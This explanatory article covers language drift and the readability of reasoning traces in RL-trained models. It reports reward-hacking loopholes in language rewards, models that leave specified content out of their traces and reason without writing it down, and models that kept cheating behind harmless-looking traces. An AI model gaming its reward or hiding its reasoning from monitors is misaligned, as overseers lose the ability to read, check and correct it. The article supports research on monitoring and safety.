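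Fan and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The original model scored 35.9%. Accuracy-only training lowered this to 21.0%, while training with a language reward raised it to 39.9%. On three other tests of language understanding, the model with the language reward scored slightly below the original. In these tests, the language reward did little harm outside mathematics and may have prevented a large loss, though part of that loss could come from answers that the scoring software couldn't read.

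A fixed bonus is the same for every language, even though preserving some languages sacrifices more accuracy than preserving others. Park and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of language consistency instead. The training software would raise the weight of the language reward when consistency started to drop and lower it again once consistency recovered. They did not test this, but it would avoid having to guess in advance how much more accurate the model is in English.

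### What does the language reward miss?

A language reward depends on software that recognises languages, and this software can misclassify technical words. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a Chinese response about the shortest route between four points mentions Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding such routes. Their word counter treats anything in Latin letters as English, so it counts "Dijkstra" against the response, although a Chinese mathematician might well write the name that way. They report that English headings, technical terms and abbreviations are the main reasons responses in other languages still contain some "English".

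With a proportional reward, a few English technical terms lower the score only slightly. A strict penalty is riskier, because one misjudged passage can turn the reward for a correct solution into −1. A model could avoid the penalty by dropping useful technical terms or replacing them with vague translations. But a proportional reward is easier to exploit. If a model reasoned in a short English passage and surrounded it with Ukrainian filler, most of the words would still be Ukrainian.

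Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar loophole in their own reward before training their Greek model. They wrote 28 test responses designed to earn reward dishonestly, and three exposed flaws in the draft. One of the three, a passage of fluent Greek with no calculation, received full marks. They then required the trace to contain an intermediate value that didn't just repeat the answer. They made this change before training because a model that learns to exploit a flaw keeps the habit in its parameters even after the reward is corrected.

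Text that is genuinely in the wanted language can still be badly written. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned NVIDIA's NemotronH model by imitation, 97.4% of its traces passed their test for Greek, which only counts letters. In a separate test of its written Greek, another language model judged only 27 of 57 responses to be grammatical. It had judged 13 of 58 to be grammatical before the fine-tuning, so the model's grammar had improved, but about half of its responses still had errors that counting letters can't detect. The sample is small and the judge may have made mistakes, but these probably don't explain the whole gap between 97.4% and 47%.

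The prompt language can also be the wrong target. A Greek speaker might want English reasoning to show to a colleague, and a reward that always favours the prompt language would discourage the model from following that instruction. Training on example reasoning traces can cause the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained an earlier version of their Qwen model only on Greek traces, and it failed to follow an instruction to reason in English on all 1,000 Greek questions they tried. When they trained the model on matching Greek and English examples instead, it followed the instruction 44.8% of the time.

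In a reinforcement learning experiment, a copy of the model received a separate reward for obeying language instructions. When a prompt included such an instruction, the reward depended on the requested language rather than the question's language. The copy's compliance rose to 53.9%, while random rewards made almost no difference. The model also became slightly better at reasoning in Greek about English questions when asked, so it hadn't simply learned to prefer English.

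Compliance did improve, but less than Kirouane and Petrocheilos had hoped. They had decided in advance to call the behaviour trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%. The copy with a language reward but no separate reward for obeying reached 45.9%, below the 48.8% of the copy with neither reward. They suggest that rewarding the prompt language on most questions worked against the instructions to switch, but with only one run per reward, the three-point difference could be chance.

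Their pilot run also showed a simpler way such a reward can fail. The instruction never reached the code that calculated the reward, so the reward for obeying it was always zero. The software reported no error and trained the model as if that reward didn't exist. They have since changed the software so that training won't start if the prompts contain no language instructions, and it now checks at the end whether the instructions reached the reward code.

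## Could the same omission make reasoning unreadable?

Models trained on accuracy alone moved toward English because English helped them get answers right, but the reward did not require English or any other human language. A correct answer reached through a private shorthand would have received the same reward. That would be a greater loss than a switch to English, because nobody could read or translate the shorthand.

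In their October 2026 paper, Sullivan and Koller ask whether accuracy-only training can move a model's reasoning out of human language altogether. They prove that it can in principle, then use small models to study when it happens in practice.

### Distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller imagine a probability distribution $P$ over everything people might write in response to a question $q$, including both the reasoning and the answer. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the proofs only need it to exist and stay fixed. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

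$$
\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid q)\big)\right],
$$

which is the KL divergence between human responses and the model's, averaged over questions. It is large when the model rarely produces things that people often write, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a person might write.

Their first theorem is that drift can grow without limit during accuracy-only training while the expected reward never falls. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the correct answer, but only after the trace that people would be least likely to write. It blends the starting model with this extreme one and gradually increases the extreme model's share. Accuracy can't fall because the extreme model is never wrong, but drift grows without limit because every other trace becomes less and less likely.

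In the proof, any sequence of models counts as a training run if the expected reward never falls. The proof therefore shows where training could take a model without losing reward, but doesn't predict where GRPO will take it. The extreme model must also reach the right answer from a trace that may contain no reasoning, whereas real models often need their traces. When Sullivan and Koller gave their trained models traces of similar length from other questions, the original answers became much less likely. Accuracy-only training therefore favours traces that are useful to the model, but doesn't require them to be useful to anyone else.

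The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, puts a finite limit on drift. The training loss rises when the model gives low probability to the examples. If the loss never exceeds its starting value, the model can't move arbitrarily far from the examples, which are a fixed distance from human language. The limit may still be high, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a model can drift further under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning on the same task.

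### How much reward would a limit on drift cost?

According to the third theorem, whatever limit a developer sets on drift, loosening it lets a model earn a higher expected reward. The proof takes the best model within the limit and mixes in a little of a model that is always right. The mixture earns more than the best model within the limit, so it must be outside the limit. A model that is always right has infinite drift because it gives zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes give.

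Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that making the most advanced models' reasoning easier to monitor would harm performance. The theorem doesn't establish that, because all the drift it requires can occur in the answers.

Suppose people get 90% of questions right, and a model writes exactly the traces that people write but makes fewer mistakes in its final answers. For simplicity, assume that each question has only one possible wrong answer and that accuracy doesn't depend on the trace. If the model is right with probability $p$, its drift is

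$$
0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{p} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-p}.
$$

This comes to 0.14 at 99% accuracy, 0.37 at 99.9% and 0.60 at 99.99%. Each further tenfold cut in mistakes adds about 0.23, so drift has no upper limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Every trace would still be ordinary human writing. A developer who capped drift at 0.60 would give up at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The theorem implies that any cap on drift loses some accuracy, but the loss could be too small to notice.

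Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift can come from the answers alone, but argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a task that people usually get wrong. If a model wrote typical human traces followed by correct answers, faulty reasoning would regularly lead to the right result, so the words could no longer have their usual meaning.

But the model could instead write like the few people who solve such problems. Its traces would be unusual and so count as drift, but an expert could follow them. The definition also counts a loss of variety as drift. A model that always gave the same clear solution to a question would have infinite drift, because it would never use the other wordings that people use.

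Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence that constraining language harms performance, but in DeepSeek's comparison the reward lowered only the programming score, and only slightly. The larger losses in Ukrainian or Thai are not conclusive either, because those experiments kept models in a language they reasoned in less well. Keeping models readable in their best language may harm performance much less.

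### Tasks that the model cannot already do

If a model can already solve a task some of the time, training can just make its successful responses more common. Sullivan and Koller expect little drift in this case, since earlier research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If the model can't solve the task, it has to discover new behaviour, and they suspect that new ways of writing emerge as a side effect.

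They tested this on the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The task was GSM8K in its original English, so a switch from another language played no part. Grade-school arithmetic was hard enough for these small models to stand in for the new problems that larger models face. They trained each model with a variant of GRPO and separately by imitating written solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs.

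After answering a question, the base models went on to invent and answer more questions, but the scoring program read only the last answer. A model whose first answer was often right could therefore improve its score just by learning to stop. This explains about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement but much less of Llama's and Gemma's, which helped show how much each model already knew.

To estimate how readable the traces were, Sullivan and Koller cut each one off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-trained models then tried to guess the final answer from these fragments, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The design draws partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which argues that developers should also assess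 traces by how well weaker models can use them.

In the table, accuracy before training counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer was correct. The last two columns compare traces from reinforcement learning with traces from imitation. Negative numbers mean the reinforcement learning traces were harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
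|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The results fit the hypothesis. Llama and Gemma had the most to learn, and their traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Qwen could already do much of the task, and its traces were about equally easy to follow after either kind of training.

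The differences are probably small. Each is the area between two curves across the ten cut-off points, and the numbers make most sense if neighbouring points are counted as 1 apart. If so, Llama's −0.24 means the readers' guesses matched two to three percentage points less often on average, although the gap would be wider near the end of the trace.

The sample traces are also readable. One question asks for the price of a dog's grooming, which normally costs $100, after a 30% discount. In Llama's trace, the $100 is "the cost of the dog", but the final answer of $70 is correct. In another question, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. Gemma's trace gives Lily 100 friends, then adds 20 to get the correct total of 120. Anyone who reads English can see the mistakes in these traces. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models drift less than some frontier models do.

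Other explanations are possible. The comparison is with models trained by imitation, not with the same models before training, and imitation taught them GSM8K's own style of solution. The readers may have been trained on many such solutions, which would make those traces easier for them to complete. It is also harder to guess the answer from a trace that reaches it only in the last line than from one that reaches it early, even if a person would find both clear. With one task and three models, the effect of novelty is hard to separate from other differences between the models. Training a single model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test.

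Sullivan and Koller also had models trained with the other random seeds read the traces. Llama models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's traces than Llama models trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. They infer that each reinforcement learning run drifts in its own direction. If this also happens in larger models, a developer can't assume that one model will be able to follow another's reasoning just because both had the same training.

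### Is a switch to English a form of language drift?

Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, a model that answers Ukrainian questions in English has drifted a long way if most people would answer in Ukrainian. But they are unsure to what extent language mixing is genuine drift, because bilingual people also switch languages as they speak. The answer depends on whose writing the definition's imagined distribution describes.

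The switch to English and the development of a private shorthand may also have different causes. English could spread only because the models already produced some English reasoning and it worked better. Sullivan and Koller expect little drift when training builds on existing behaviour in this way. A private shorthand would be more likely to develop when none of the model's existing ways of reasoning worked. Harder questions could encourage both. They led Park and colleagues' Korean-speaking model to switch to English, and they are also where a model is most likely to need new behaviour.

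An overseer cares most about whether someone other than the model can still read the trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score traces for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question can follow the trace. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. In one example, a question in English asks for the longest side of a right triangle. A complete solution in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a string of random letters scores 0 for both.

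Emmons and colleagues give an English trace the lowest legibility score when the question is in Chinese, because they think a monitor should flag any unexpected change of language. They acknowledge that a later version could accept any widely used language. An overseer who reads English might prefer that version, but a private shorthand would not help any overseer.

The language-consistency measures used in the drift experiments can't detect this more serious loss. *The unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, an online discussion, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an example of unintelligible reasoning. Every word is English, so a program that counts words by script would rate the phrase as fully consistent with an English question. A language reward could therefore work as specified and still leave a trace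 that nobody understands.

### Strange passages in larger models

One participant in that discussion suggests that o3 drifted into this style because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. The participant doubts that the words are an efficient code, since such a code probably wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row.

Other evidence suggests that some unreadable passages do help the model. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write apparently nonsensical passages in otherwise valid traces, and that performance dropped considerably when those passages were removed. The model may have been using them to work something out, but removing them also leaves it with a broken trace that it would not have written, which could hurt performance too. Some strange passages could be useful, and others could just be a habit that training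 never discouraged.

Such passages appear to have been rare in the models that Emmons and colleagues tested in 2025. On difficult questions, average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum score for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no trace scored below half the maximum. The grader found foreign-language text from only one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese. But the grader was another language model, which may understand odd writing better than a person would, and it scored only responses with correct answers. The models are also more than a year old, so the results don't show how readable the newest models' traces are.

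### Readable traces that reveal less

Overseers read traces to find out what a model is doing and why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

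Recent measurements suggest that traces are becoming less reliable for monitoring, even when people can read them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how much a model can work out without writing it down and how well it can control what its trace contains. Better pre-training and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. Both measures are indirect, and neither shows that the text is becoming unreadable.

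*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

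A readable trace can also fail to support its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers often come with invalid traces, especially on harder problems. Gemma's total of 120 friends is a simple example, and translating that trace wouldn't fix its reasoning.

Rewarding models for the quality of the trace is also risky. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes earlier research in which models penalised for bad reasoning in their traces kept cheating but produced traces that looked harmless. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train on their legibility and coverage scores, because the scores could then stop being good measures.

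Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict. It favours traces that have high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that knowing the trace greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. They tested it on three models that had been deliberately trained to produce traces that were harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But mutual information doesn't require human language. A private code that fully determined the output would be at least as informative as an explanation in plain English, so developers using this reward would still need to check separately that people could read the traces.
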